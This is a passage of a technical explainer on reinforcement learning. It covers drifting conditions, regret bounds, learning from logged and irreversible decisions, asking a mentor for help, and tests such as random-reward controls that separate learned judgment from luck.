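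If both rates rise together, the rise doesn't affect the comparison between A and B, provided the policy tried both options over the same period. But if its trials of A are on average 500 episodes more recent than its trials of B, the rise adds 5 points to A's apparent lead.

Delayed results make the problem worse. If results arrive 500 episodes after the decision, even the newest ones reflect a success rate that has since moved by 5 points, and changing the window can't remove that error. A trainer who is confident the drift is steady can fit a straight line to the outcomes and extend it to the present. However, the fitted value at the newest outcome has about four times the variance of a plain average, and extending the line adds more variance. The method also fails when the trend changes direction.

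### What the best possible learner can achieve

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, prove a limit for every learner that chooses repeatedly among K options. They cap the total amount of change over T decisions with a variation budget, V. To measure the change, they take the largest movement in any option's expected reward at each step and add these up. They compare the learner with an oracle that always picks the option that is best at that moment. In the worst case within the budget,

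regret ≥ C × (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on K, V or T. The bound holds for budgets between 1/K and T/K.

The proof divides the T decisions into batches of length L. In each batch, one option, picked at random, has an average reward ε higher than the others. If ε is about 1/√L, no learner can reliably find that option before the batch ends, so it loses about √L per batch and T/√L in total. Shorter batches therefore increase the total loss, but each new batch uses up ε of the budget V. With T/L batches, ε × T/L can be at most V, so L must be at least about (T/V)^(2/3). At that length, the total loss is about V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), leaving out the factor for K.

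Dividing the bound by T gives an average loss per decision proportional to (KV/T)^(1/3). If conditions keep changing at the same rate, V/T stays constant and the average loss never disappears. If the total change V is fixed, the average loss can shrink as 1/T^(1/3), which is slower than the 1/√T rate under fixed conditions. This is a worst-case limit, and predictable change, such as a steady trend, can be easier to handle.

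Besbes and colleagues nearly match the bound by restarting a standard algorithm at regular intervals. For two options and a change of 0.0001 per decision, their formula gives a restart about every 520 decisions. In *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, Wei and Srivastava (2021) prove that restarts, sliding windows and gradual discounting of old outcomes all achieve the best possible order of regret.

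Later work covers Markov decision processes, in which an action also affects the next situation. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, prove a lower bound of order

(SAV)^(1/3) × H^(2/3) × T^(2/3)

where S, A and H again count the situations, actions and steps per episode, and T is the total number of steps. The budget V now also covers changes in how actions lead from one situation to the next. The loss still grows as T^(2/3), but it is larger when there are more situations to relearn.

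For N sudden changes over T episodes, *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) proves a lower bound of order √(SAH³NT) on total loss. A learner that started again after every change would lose about √(T/N) in each of N periods, or √(NT) in total. This matches how the bound grows with N and T, so in the worst case nothing learned before a change helps after it. But if N is fixed, the average loss per episode falls like 1/√T, as it does under fixed conditions. In the long run, a few sudden changes therefore cause less loss than the worst kind of drift.

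### Matching the remedy to the change

| Kind of change | Sign to watch for | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | Averages differ more the further apart in time they are | Sliding window or regular restarts | More noise, and the trainer has to estimate the rate of drift |
| Sudden shift | An option's average jumps and stays at the new level | Change detection, then a restart | Extra trials, delay and false alarms |
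| Recurring conditions | Results depend on something measurable, such as market volatility | Context as an input to the policy | More situations to learn, and no help in conditions it has never met |
| Reaction to the policy | Returns fall where the new policy operates, but not where the old one does | Longer episodes, or comparisons of whole policies | Later and fewer results |

Change detection lets a learner use a long record while conditions are stable and discard it when they change. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines an ordinary learning algorithm with a detector and a schedule of forced trials. The detector splits each option's record at every possible point and compares the averages before and after. If the difference is too large to be chance, the learner restarts. The forced trials are necessary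 because a good learner rarely tries options that look inferior, so it could miss an improvement in one of them.

If the record from before the change is long, detecting a 10-point change in B by the medical standard used earlier takes about 200 new trials of B, and detecting a 5-point change takes about 785. A detector that tests after every trial needs more trials, because it has more chances to raise a false alarm. If the policy chooses B only 1% of the time, 200 trials take 20,000 episodes. Forcing B in 5% of episodes cuts this to 4,000, but loses about 10 successes if A is still 5 points better.

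*DARLING* applies the same idea to Markov decision processes, with separate probing episodes whose results go only to the detector. Both methods beat their competitors in simulations, including some with gradual drift. Their guarantees hold only when changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart. If A's rate falls from 55% to 45% and recovers before the detector reacts, the record can look like a steady 50%. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) counts such confounding, along with delayed and missed detections, among the costs of learning.

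Wei and Luo's *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) introduced MASTER, an algorithm they claimed achieves optimal regret without knowing the amount of change in advance. But Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) proved in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that MASTER's tests can't detect any change in runs shorter than 1.24 billion steps, so in practice it restarts at random. In *DARLING*, the same researchers report an error in MASTER's regret proof and see no way to fix it. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) proves a lower bound on the performance lost by having to adapt to an unknown amount of change. A trainer with old records should therefore use them to estimate how fast conditions have changed.

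### When the policy changes its own conditions

The derivation of the policy gradient assumed that the policy's parameters don't affect the expected return q(a) of each action. Competitors who adapt to the policy break this assumption. The true gradient then has two parts:

∇J = Σ ∇π(a) q(a) + Σ π(a) ∇q(a)

The usual estimate contains only the first.

Suppose a shop's policy cuts prices with probability p, and a rival cuts its own prices more often as p rises. The shop earns 1.2 − 0.6p on days when it cuts prices and 1 − 0.6p on other days. Cutting always earns 0.2 more on the day, so the average update always favours it. But the average profit is

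p(1.2 − 0.6p) + (1 − p)(1 − 0.6p) = 1 − 0.4p

which falls from 1 to 0.6 as the policy moves from never cutting to always cutting. More episodes, shorter windows and restarts don't help, because the estimate is already right about the rival's current behaviour. The missing part is the rival's response to the change in policy.

The trainer can lengthen the episode until the return includes rivals' response, but this makes credit harder to assign. Alternatively, they can keep each policy fixed until rivals have reacted, then compare average profits across periods or separate markets. Each period then provides only one observation of how rivals respond, even if it includes thousands of sales. If rivals adapt slowly, windows and restarts can at least keep up with them. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* applies its restart method to a slowly adapting opponent.

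### FutureWorld's daily training

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on its forecasts of real events as those events resolve. Each evening at 20:00, the system selects 500 yes-or-no questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model searches the web and makes four forecasts per question. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, scores the forecasts with the Brier score and updates the model with GRPO.

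On average, 35.65% of questions had no retrievable outcome by then, and the system discarded them, leaving about 320 questions a day. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes outcomes that may become available later. It could also introduce bias if late or postponed events tend to have different answers, as the clinic's missing patients did.

They trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days, or about 2,600 resolved questions at that rate. They tested the untrained version and all eight daily versions of each model on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose from one version to the next, while the Brier score and the calibration error fell. The final versions also did better than the untrained ones in most subject areas.

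The results are good evidence that small models can learn from next-day outcomes. They are much weaker evidence that the models kept up with a changing world. Eight days is too short to include much lasting change, and better calibration or web searching would help with questions from any period. A useful control would be a model trained on the same number of questions from a year earlier.

All 500 test questions came from one day, so the results can't show how much performance varies between days. A second test covered five days, with at most 50 questions a day in several formats, and all three trained models scored higher than their untrained versions. But scores on this benchmark vary widely from day to day. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search scored from 21.7 to 47.4 out of 100 over four consecutive days, with no training in between.

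### Tests on later market periods

Trading experiments offer longer records, but few test a policy under several kinds of market conditions. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that most evaluations of language-model traders cover six to twelve months of a single market regime. One system's reported 23% gain on Microsoft shares became a 22% loss in a controlled re-evaluation. The Chinese share-picking experiment by Sun and colleagues has a similar limit, since prices were rising in both China and the US during its four test months.

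*When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, 2026) provides a more informative comparison. Yang trained trading policies on data from 2023 and 2024, then tested them on each half of 2025. Tariff news made markets volatile in the first half, and the second was calmer. Some policies also received context: economic indicators (such as market volatility), scores that a language model extracted from company news, or both. The table gives Sharpe ratios, which divide average return by its variability.

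| Inputs | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Prices and news | −0.41 | 1.00 |
| Prices and economic indicators | −0.01 | 1.10 |
| Prices, news and economic indicators | −0.27 | 1.04 |

The news scores seemed to hurt in the first half and help in the second, so testing on only one half would have given a misleading answer. But five training runs per version are too few to confirm either effect. None of the first-half differences from the price-only policy was statistically significant, and neither was the second-half gain from using all the inputs. A Sharpe ratio measured over 120 trading days has a standard error of about 1.4 from market luck alone, although comparing policies on the same days removes some of that error. Holding a fund that tracks the US market had a Sharpe ratio of 1.76 in the second half, better than every trained policy.

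Retraining on newer data had mixed results in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a student project dated 2021 in which five algorithms traded US shares in 2019 and 2020. Retraining before each new period raised the annual return of three algorithms, barely changed that of a fourth and cut the fifth's from 55.5% to 29.8%. The project had no repeated runs, so the differences could be luck. Retraining also kept all the old data, so the results don't show whether discarding it helps.

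*EvolveTrade* (2026) tested language-model agents that revised their policies while trading. The tests covered six separate months with different market conditions. The revised policies often did better than fixed ones, but each month had only about 21 trading days.

*AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) uses a much longer test, with 22 consecutive half-year periods from 2014 to 2024. For each period, it trains on 36 months of data, uses the next six months to select a model and tests on the six after that. The test periods cover many market conditions, but the training data are on average 27 months old by the middle of each test.

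## Learning from real decisions that cannot be reset or replayed

Even under stable conditions, many real decisions give a learner only one chance. This can mean three different things, each with its own remedies:

- The situation never recurs. A company considers a particular candidate once, and sees how they perform only if it hires them.
- The learner can't return to the start. A robot that has pushed a cup out of reach has to carry on without it.
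- A mistake can't be undone. A patient who dies from a drug can't try another one.

These problems can occur separately. For example, a lender never meets the same applicant twice, but one bad loan doesn't stop it from making more loans.

### Learning from similar cases

No outcome can show whether hiring a particular person was right. A policy can learn only which choice does better on average across cases it treats as similar. Election forecasting models also learn from groups of similar cases, since each election happens only once. Which cases a policy treats as similar depends largely on what its input contains.

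Suppose a quarter of patients carry a gene variant that makes treatment A work badly. A succeeds in 25% of carriers and 65% of other patients, or 55% overall. Treatment B succeeds in 50% of both groups. If the charts don't record the gene, a policy trained on outcomes learns to give everyone A. That is good judgment given the charts, although carriers are half as likely to recover as they would be with B. If the charts include a gene test, the policy can learn to give carriers B, which raises the overall success rate to 61%.

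Each extra fact used to group patients leaves fewer outcomes per group, and with enough facts every group contains only one patient. The trainer should therefore favour facts that are likely to change which action is better.

### Reweighting past decisions

A trainer can also learn from decisions that other people made. But the records of those decisions show how the old decision rule performed, and a new policy would choose differently. The usual correction is importance sampling, which is also used for episodes from an older policy. In this setting it is called inverse-probability weighting, which *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (2023) credits to Horvitz and Thompson (1952).

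Let record i contain a situation xᵢ, an action aᵢ and a return rᵢ. If the old rule chose actions with probability π₀ and the new policy would choose them with probability π, then

estimated value of the new policy = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

The estimate is unbiased. In situation x, the old rule chooses action a with probability π₀(a | x), and the expected return is q(x, a). The average of one term is therefore

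Σ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × q(x, a) = Σ π(a | x) q(x, a)

where the sums run over actions. The old probabilities cancel and leave the new policy's expected return in that situation. Averaging over situations gives its overall value.

This method can correct for the confounding in the earlier clinic's records, where A looked worse than B (46% against 59%) because doctors gave it to 80% of severe cases but only 20% of mild ones. To estimate the recovery rate if every patient received A, each severe patient on A counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and each mild patient on A counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. Among 1,000 patients, 160 severe and 70 mild ones recover on A, so the estimated rate is (160 × 1.25 + 70 × 5) / 1,000 = 55%. The same calculation gives 50% for B.

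The correction works only if the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the result. If they left out severity, the trainer would see only that half of all patients received A. Every patient on A would then count twice, and A's estimate would still be 46%.

### Actions that the old rule rarely chose

Weighting makes the estimate noisy when the old rule rarely chose the action. The table shows the cost of estimating A's success rate of 55% from records in which the old rule chose A with a fixed probability:

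| How often the old rule chose A | Weight of each A record | Variance of one term | Records for a standard error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0.25 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.80 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.2 | 52,000 |
| 2% | 50 | 27.2 | 272,000 |

In the last row, a term is 50 if the patient received A and recovered, which happens in 1.1% of records, and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 records, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points, which is slightly more than the gap between A and B.

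A model that predicts returns can reduce this noise. The trainer weights only the difference between the actual return and the prediction, then adds back the average prediction for the new policy. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) explains that this "doubly robust" estimate is unbiased if either the model or the recorded probabilities are correct. In the 2% case, a perfect model lowers the variance from 27.2 to 12.4. The remaining variance comes from luck in the few outcomes of A, which no model can remove.

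Comparing many policies on the same records introduces another error. Each estimate is unbiased for a policy chosen in advance, but the policy with the highest estimate has usually had good luck. *Taming the Monster* (2014) notes that estimates of regret are biased for this reason. If 20 equally good policies have independent errors of about 5 points each, the one with the highest estimate will look about 9 points better than it is, on average.

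### Decisions that everyone made the same way

If doctors gave treatment A to every patient with a severe case, the records don't show how treatment B works in severe cases. B might cure all of these patients or none of them, and the records would look the same, so collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help.

The weighting formula has no terms for the missing cases, so it treats their returns as zero without flagging the gap. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, B looks useless for severe patients. If success earns 0 and failure earns −1, B looks perfect, and a policy trained on the estimate would learn to give B to every severe patient. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that learning from such records can "fail catastrophically".

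A trainer can leave out situations in which everyone chose the same action, but *DOLCE* (2025) points out that the estimate then describes a different population. A strict cutoff sometimes helps. If a bank lends only to applicants with a credit score of at least 600, it could learn something about the effects of refusal by comparing what later happens to applicants who scored 599 and 601, since they are nearly alike. But it would still not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid a loan.

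When a treatment involves many decisions, the records may include few patients who were treated throughout as a new policy would have treated them, even if doctors varied each decision. Suppose that at each of 20 decisions, doctors had an 80% chance of choosing what the new policy would choose. Only about 1.2% of patients would then have received the new policy's whole treatment. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) therefore recommends policies that stay close to what physicians already do. It adds that no algorithm can find an excellent treatment in old records if clinicians never tried it.

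*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a policy learned from medical records that recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis. Either of two problems with the records could produce such advice. Few severely ill patients go without aggressive treatment, so there is little evidence of how they would fare without it. Those who receive it are also more likely to die because they are sicker, which can make the treatment look harmful.

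### Learning without returning to the start

Ordinary training resets the situation after each episode, so a failed attempt doesn't change the starting conditions of the next one. Without resets, the policy's earlier mistakes affect which situations come up later.

Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with simulated tasks such as hunting deer and gathering ingredients for a salad. In the salad task, an agent trained without resets got stuck in corners and rarely earned a reward. Two changes to the training environment helped:

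- Environment shaping makes the task easier at first, for instance by adding tame deer that walk towards the agent. Once the agent has caught them, only the wary deer remain.
- Dynamism makes the surroundings change by themselves, for instance by having deer wander at random. The agent then meets new situations even before it has learned to do anything useful.

Agents trained without resets in dynamic environments did better than agents trained with resets, even though all were tested in the original environments. This approach doesn't need earlier data, but it does need a training environment that already changes enough or that the trainer can partly control.

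*You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies single-life reinforcement learning, in which an agent has one long trial to complete a task once, such as retrieving an object from a collapsed building. The agent starts with data from a related environment, such as the same building before the collapse. The method trains a classifier to distinguish old situations in that data from new ones the agent meets, giving more weight to old situations with a high expected return. The agent earns a reward for reaching situations that resemble the valuable old ones, which guides it back when it strays from them. On four simulated tasks, the method was 20–60% more successful than other methods. It needs relevant earlier data, though not expert demonstrations, and it assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake.

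*Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey, 2023) identifies when one long run can replace many short ones. The process must be ergodic, meaning that averages over one long enough run match averages over many separate runs. A robot that wanders freely between two rooms meets this condition, because every long run includes both rooms in the same proportions. If a door can lock behind the robot, each run ends in one room, so no single run matches the average over many.

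"Maximum Diffusion Reinforcement Learning" presents a method that rewards an agent for moving through varied situations as well as for doing its task. The paper proves that if an algorithm can reliably find a nearly optimal policy for this combined goal over many attempts, one continuous run will eventually do equally well. The guarantee doesn't require earlier data, but it sets no time limit and doesn't hold if some moves are irreversible. In the experiments, a simulated swimmer learned about as well in one continuous run as over many attempts. A simulated ant, which can get stuck on its back, had much less consistent results.

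More recent work looks for easier substitutes for resets. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) finds that returning a robot's body to its starting position helps mainly by making the robot explore. Whenever performance stalled or fell, making the policy's choices more random recovered what was lost without such resets, including on a real robot.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CRONOS*, tested two large pretrained robot models on simulated tasks of the form "put this object on that one". They varied how often the simulator put the scene back in order during training:

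| Scene reset after | Success, OpenVLA | Success, SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 65% | 65% |
| Every 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| Every 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

The arm's position caused part of this drop, because the demonstrations used in pretraining usually started from one fixed pose. A robot can return its arm to that pose between tasks without human help, and doing so raised SpatialVLA's success by 25 points with resets every 4 tasks and by 10 points with resets every 32.

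Objects that fell off the table or out of reach were a larger problem, since every later attempt failed and gave the model nothing to learn from. With the arm correction in place, resetting the scene whenever an object was lost this way raised success from 14% to 64%. Resetting at these moments also worked best when all methods had the same total number of resets. Training the robot to put objects back didn't help, because that was as hard to learn as the original tasks.

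Models trained with a reset every four tasks coped better with unfamiliar layouts and task sequences than those trained with a reset after every task.

### Mistakes that end the learning

If every trial carries a 1% risk of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of ruin is 63%. To keep the chance of ruin over 100 trials below 5%, the risk per trial must be at most about 1 in 2,000. Telling treatment A from B reliably takes about 3,120 episodes. Even at a 0.1% risk per episode, a learner would have a 96% chance of ruin before finishing.

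Trying risky actions less and less often doesn't solve the problem. A learner that stops exploring too soon may never find the best action, as with committal policies. But if an action carries a fixed risk of ruin each time, a learner that never stops trying it is certain to be ruined eventually, however rarely it tries.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) measured the effect of irreversible mistakes with a simulated robot arm that moved objects near a table's edge. As the safety margin shrank, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for policies trained without resets, and stayed at zero for policies trained with them. It also stayed at zero when a shelf within the arm's reach caught the objects, although they left the table just as often, so the failures were caused by irreversibility rather than the difficulty of the task.

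The safety system predicts the agent's chance of recovery and takes control when that chance looks too low. In a navigation task with a small trap, it cut the share of trapped runs from 63% to zero. With the next larger trap, it cut the share from 85% to 21%, but with the two largest it made almost no difference. In a harder test with the robot arm, it predicted falls very accurately, but at the most dangerous setting about 95% of runs still ended in a fall. A version given exact information about which states were recoverable did no better, because the object was already sliding and the arm couldn't reach around to stop it.

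### Asking for help

Without outside information, no learner can guarantee a good result when mistakes are permanent. If one of two unfamiliar actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, the learner can only guess.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) allow the learner to ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. Each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of avoiding it throughout is the product of these probabilities. The learner never observes the probabilities. It can assume only that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

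Being able to ask a mentor for help does not guarantee that a learner will avoid catastrophe. If the learner asks about a share of decisions that shrinks towards zero, its worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 100%, even if the mentor never fails. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and uses an independent coin toss to decide which of two actions is safe in each, so an answer in one section gives the learner no information about the others.

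Suppose a learner faces a million decisions spread evenly over 30,000 sections and asks for help 1,000 times. It leaves at least 29,000 sections unexplored, and in those it chooses wrongly about half the time. If the risk rises by at most one unit per unit of distance and the whole range has length 1, a wrong choice has, on average, a 1 in 120,000 chance of causing catastrophe. But the learner makes about 480,000 wrong choices, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%.

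The result changes if the mentor follows a rule the learner could learn in an ordinary, safe setting. Suppose the mentor gives a drug whenever blood pressure exceeds an unknown cutoff. Each answer from the mentor narrows the cutoff's possible range, and soon only a few patients fall within it. In general, the set of rules the mentor might follow must have a finite VC dimension. This is the largest number of situations for which those rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no, and it is 1 for a single cutoff. The situations also must not be too concentrated in a few places. If an opponent can choose them freely, the rules must meet a stricter condition.

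The algorithm asks the mentor for help on a small random share of decisions and gives less weight to rules that disagree with the answers, which limits the number of mistakes. It also asks when no earlier answer recommended its proposed action in a similar enough situation, which limits the harm from each mistake. As the number of decisions grows, the share on which it asks for help and its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor both approach zero.

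That result covers only avoiding catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend it to earning a high total reward in a world with infinitely many situations and no resets. They measure loss as how much less reward the learner earns than a mentor who starts from the same place and makes every decision, so the loss includes all the reward the learner misses after an irreversible wrong turn. They prove that the average loss per decision and the share of decisions on which the learner asks for help both approach zero.

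This can take a very long time. If n numbers describe a situation, both quantities shrink roughly as 1/T^(1/(2n+2)) after T decisions. Ignoring constant factors, after a million decisions the share of decisions on which the algorithm asks a question falls to 3% when n is 1, but only to 53% when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs to know the set of possible rules and to measure the similarity between situations perfectly.

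When no mentor is available, the learner may still be able to do nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, give it a safe option worth 0 and a familiar policy whose losses can be arbitrarily large. They prove that a learner that always tries the policy on the first case can have an infinite expected loss. Their algorithm tries the policy only on cases close to those where it is known to work, and stops using it where the results show harm. But a learner that does nothing doesn't find out what acting would have done, so if every case is unfamiliar, no algorithm can learn safely.

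### Practical ways to reduce the risk

A policy can make fatal mistakes in a simulator without real harm. But the simulator may misrepresent the dangers, especially if nobody has observed them. If it sets the risk of ruin at 0.1% per trial when the true risk is 1%, the simulated chance of ruin over 100 trials is about 10% instead of about 63%.

Small reversible trials replace some of the simulator's assumptions with real results. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a second policy to return the robot to its starting state. Before each action, this policy estimates whether it could still bring the robot back, and takes over if that seems unlikely. In a simulated task of pushing a puck, the method eventually reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. But the second policy can misjudge a danger it has never encountered, and Shaik and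 Venkataraman found that an agent using the method got trapped in nearly every run at their most dangerous setting. A small trial may also miss harms that appear only at full scale, such as losses when a trade is large enough to move the market.

A trainer can randomize when either choice is acceptable. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) recommends keeping every action's probability above a minimum, so that the records can be used to train later policies. Raising the share of patients who receive treatment A from 2% to 10% cuts the number of records needed by about four-fifths. If A's recovery rate is 5 percentage points lower than B's, four fewer patients per 1,000 would recover as a result. The results apply to the low-stakes cases in the experiment, and the better action may differ in the severe cases where nobody was willing to randomize.

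Human advice can cover those severe cases, but the guarantees are only that the learner will do nearly as well as its adviser. If each of the adviser's choices carries a 0.1% risk of ruin, following 1,000 of them gives a 63% chance of ruin. The learner also has to recognize an unfamiliar situation early enough for advice to help, which the robot arm couldn't do once the object was sliding.

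## Testing whether a trained policy learned judgment or luck

A policy's returns can rise because it makes better choices or because training has fitted it to lucky outcomes. Several tests help tell the two apart, and each can miss errors that another would catch.

| Test | What it needs | Result that points to luck | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw the outcomes | A simulator, or known odds for the chance events | The score falls under fresh chance events | Whether the simulator is right |
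| Retrain on other outcomes | Several full training runs | The runs choose differently in the same situations | An error that all the runs share |
| Use later outcomes | Results from after the training period | The lead over the untrained policy disappears | Whether luck or changed conditions caused the drop |
| Plant decisions | Cases with known expected returns | The policy prefers an option that usually wins but loses on average | How well the policy estimates odds itself |
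| Make irrelevant changes | Reworded cases | The choice changes more often than when the same case is repeated | Whether a stable choice is right |
| Train with random rewards | Several more training runs | The policy gains about as much as it did from real outcomes | What real rewards would do for another model |

### Redrawing the outcomes

An evaluator can redraw the outcomes by keeping the situations and the policy's choices fixed, rerunning the simulator with new random numbers, and averaging the returns. If this average is well below the training score, the training score was partly luck. Scoring the untrained policy in the same way shows how much of the improvement from training remains with the new outcomes. A simulator fitted only to the training outcomes would reproduce their luck, so it has to draw on other data.

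When evaluators can't rerun the events but know their odds, as in card games, they can subtract luck from the recorded result. *AIVAT* (2016) adds a correction for each chance event, equal to the expected value before the event minus the estimated value after it. If a player's position is worth 10 on average before a card and 25 after it, the correction is −15. The corrections average zero even when the value estimates are poor, so the evaluation stays unbiased. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), the original AIVAT experiments needed less than a tenth of the usual number of trials.

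### Retraining on other outcomes

Policies trained on different samples of outcomes can earn the same score while making opposite choices, so the evaluator should compare what they do in the same situations. With 100 trials each of treatments A and B, a training run that picks whichever treatment did better in its trials has a 24% chance of picking the worse one, so two independent runs would disagree 2 × 0.76 × 0.24 = 36% of the time. If the treatments were equally good, the runs would disagree 50% of the time.

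A trainer without a simulator can split the record and train on each part, although each run then has fewer outcomes. Training again on the same outcomes with a new random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) shows how much disagreement between runs comes from the training procedure.

The random seed used in training can affect results more than the change a researcher wants to study. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) trained a simulated government to set taxes, with and without the power to pay a basic income. Adding the basic income typically changed average GDP less than 15% as much as changing the seed did. Sharma suspects that the seed determines which of a few tax regimes the training settles on.

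The runs may all share an error, such as the clinic's missing records, so their agreement doesn't prove good judgment. When the options are equally good, it doesn't matter if the runs disagree.

### Later outcomes, planted decisions and irrelevant changes

Scoring the policy on outcomes from after the training period exposes it to chance events it didn't train on. The evaluator should also score the untrained policy and a simple fixed rule on the same cases, since an easy period raises every score. If the trained policy's lead over both disappears, the evaluator can redraw outcomes under the training conditions to help explain why, and if the lead disappears there too, it was probably luck.

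Testing on later cases also guards against memorized answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. The model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, but it never did so on a newer benchmark.

An evaluator can test a policy on planted decisions whose expected returns are known, as in Levy's coin-flip experiment. For example, the policy could choose between a sure gain of 1 and a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 2 and a 10% chance of losing 20. The gamble's expected return is −0.2, but a policy trained on too few losses may prefer it. The test should also include gambles worth taking, or a policy that always avoids risk would pass.

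Changing a customer's name or the order of the options should not change the policy's choice, unless the change carries information about the return. But a policy that samples its answers sometimes changes its choice even when the case is identical. If it picks A 90% of the time and B otherwise, two answers to the same case differ 18% of the time. Only a higher rate for reworded cases is a warning sign. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check that compares two samples from the same model. Its statistical analysis groups all paraphrases of a question into one unit, because the paraphrases are not independent.

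### Training with random rewards

Training can raise a score even when the rewards carry no information. To measure this, a trainer repeats the run with the same model, prompts and settings, but draws each reward at random, regardless of the response. Every response then has the same expected reward, so Youden's index and the true gradient are both zero. Individual runs still drift at random, so the trainer needs to average several. In forecasting, swapping outcomes between questions would leave some information in the rewards, because forecasts near the overall rate would still earn better scores.

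Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used this control to compare training algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, a method related to the natural gradient. Both improved the model when the rewards were correct. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably even with random rewards, and GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another. Those opposite results could be random drift, but in a simpler experiment with two equally good options, GRPO tended towards the one that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not, which suggests that GRPO has a bias.

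One possible cause is the clipping that PPO and GRPO apply to probabilities instead of returns. When they reuse a batch of responses for several updates, a good reward stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by about 20%, and a bad reward stops lowering it once it has shrunk by about 20%. Wu and colleagues point out that a token with a probability of 85% can never reach its upper limit of 102% but can fall below its lower limit of 68%. Below that limit, only good rewards still affect the token's probability. Clipping can therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write.

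Experiments conflict on whether clipping explains the gains from random rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B with clipping, while without it performance rose or fell by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also calculate that the ordinary updates are at least 17 times as large as clipping's effect. This doesn't rule clipping out, because under random rewards the ordinary updates average zero, while a bias accumulates. If the bias always pointed the same way, it would catch up with noise 17 times its size after about 300 updates. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

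### What a gain from random rewards implies

If random rewards improve a model for any reason, a trainer can't assume that the whole gain from correct rewards came from the information in them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and Shao and colleagues raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards and by 21.4 with random ones. Only the 7.7-point difference is evidence that the model learned from the information in the rewards. It may have learned more than that from the correct rewards, if they produced some of the other 21.4 points in a different way than random rewards did, but the scores alone can't show this.

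Much of the gain probably came from strengthening the model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. Making the untrained model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points. A fair comparison therefore gives the untrained model a good prompt too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a trained model should at least beat an untrained one that has worked examples in its prompt.

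Random rewards can also make a model worse. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%. A random-reward control is therefore informative only for the model and prompts it uses.

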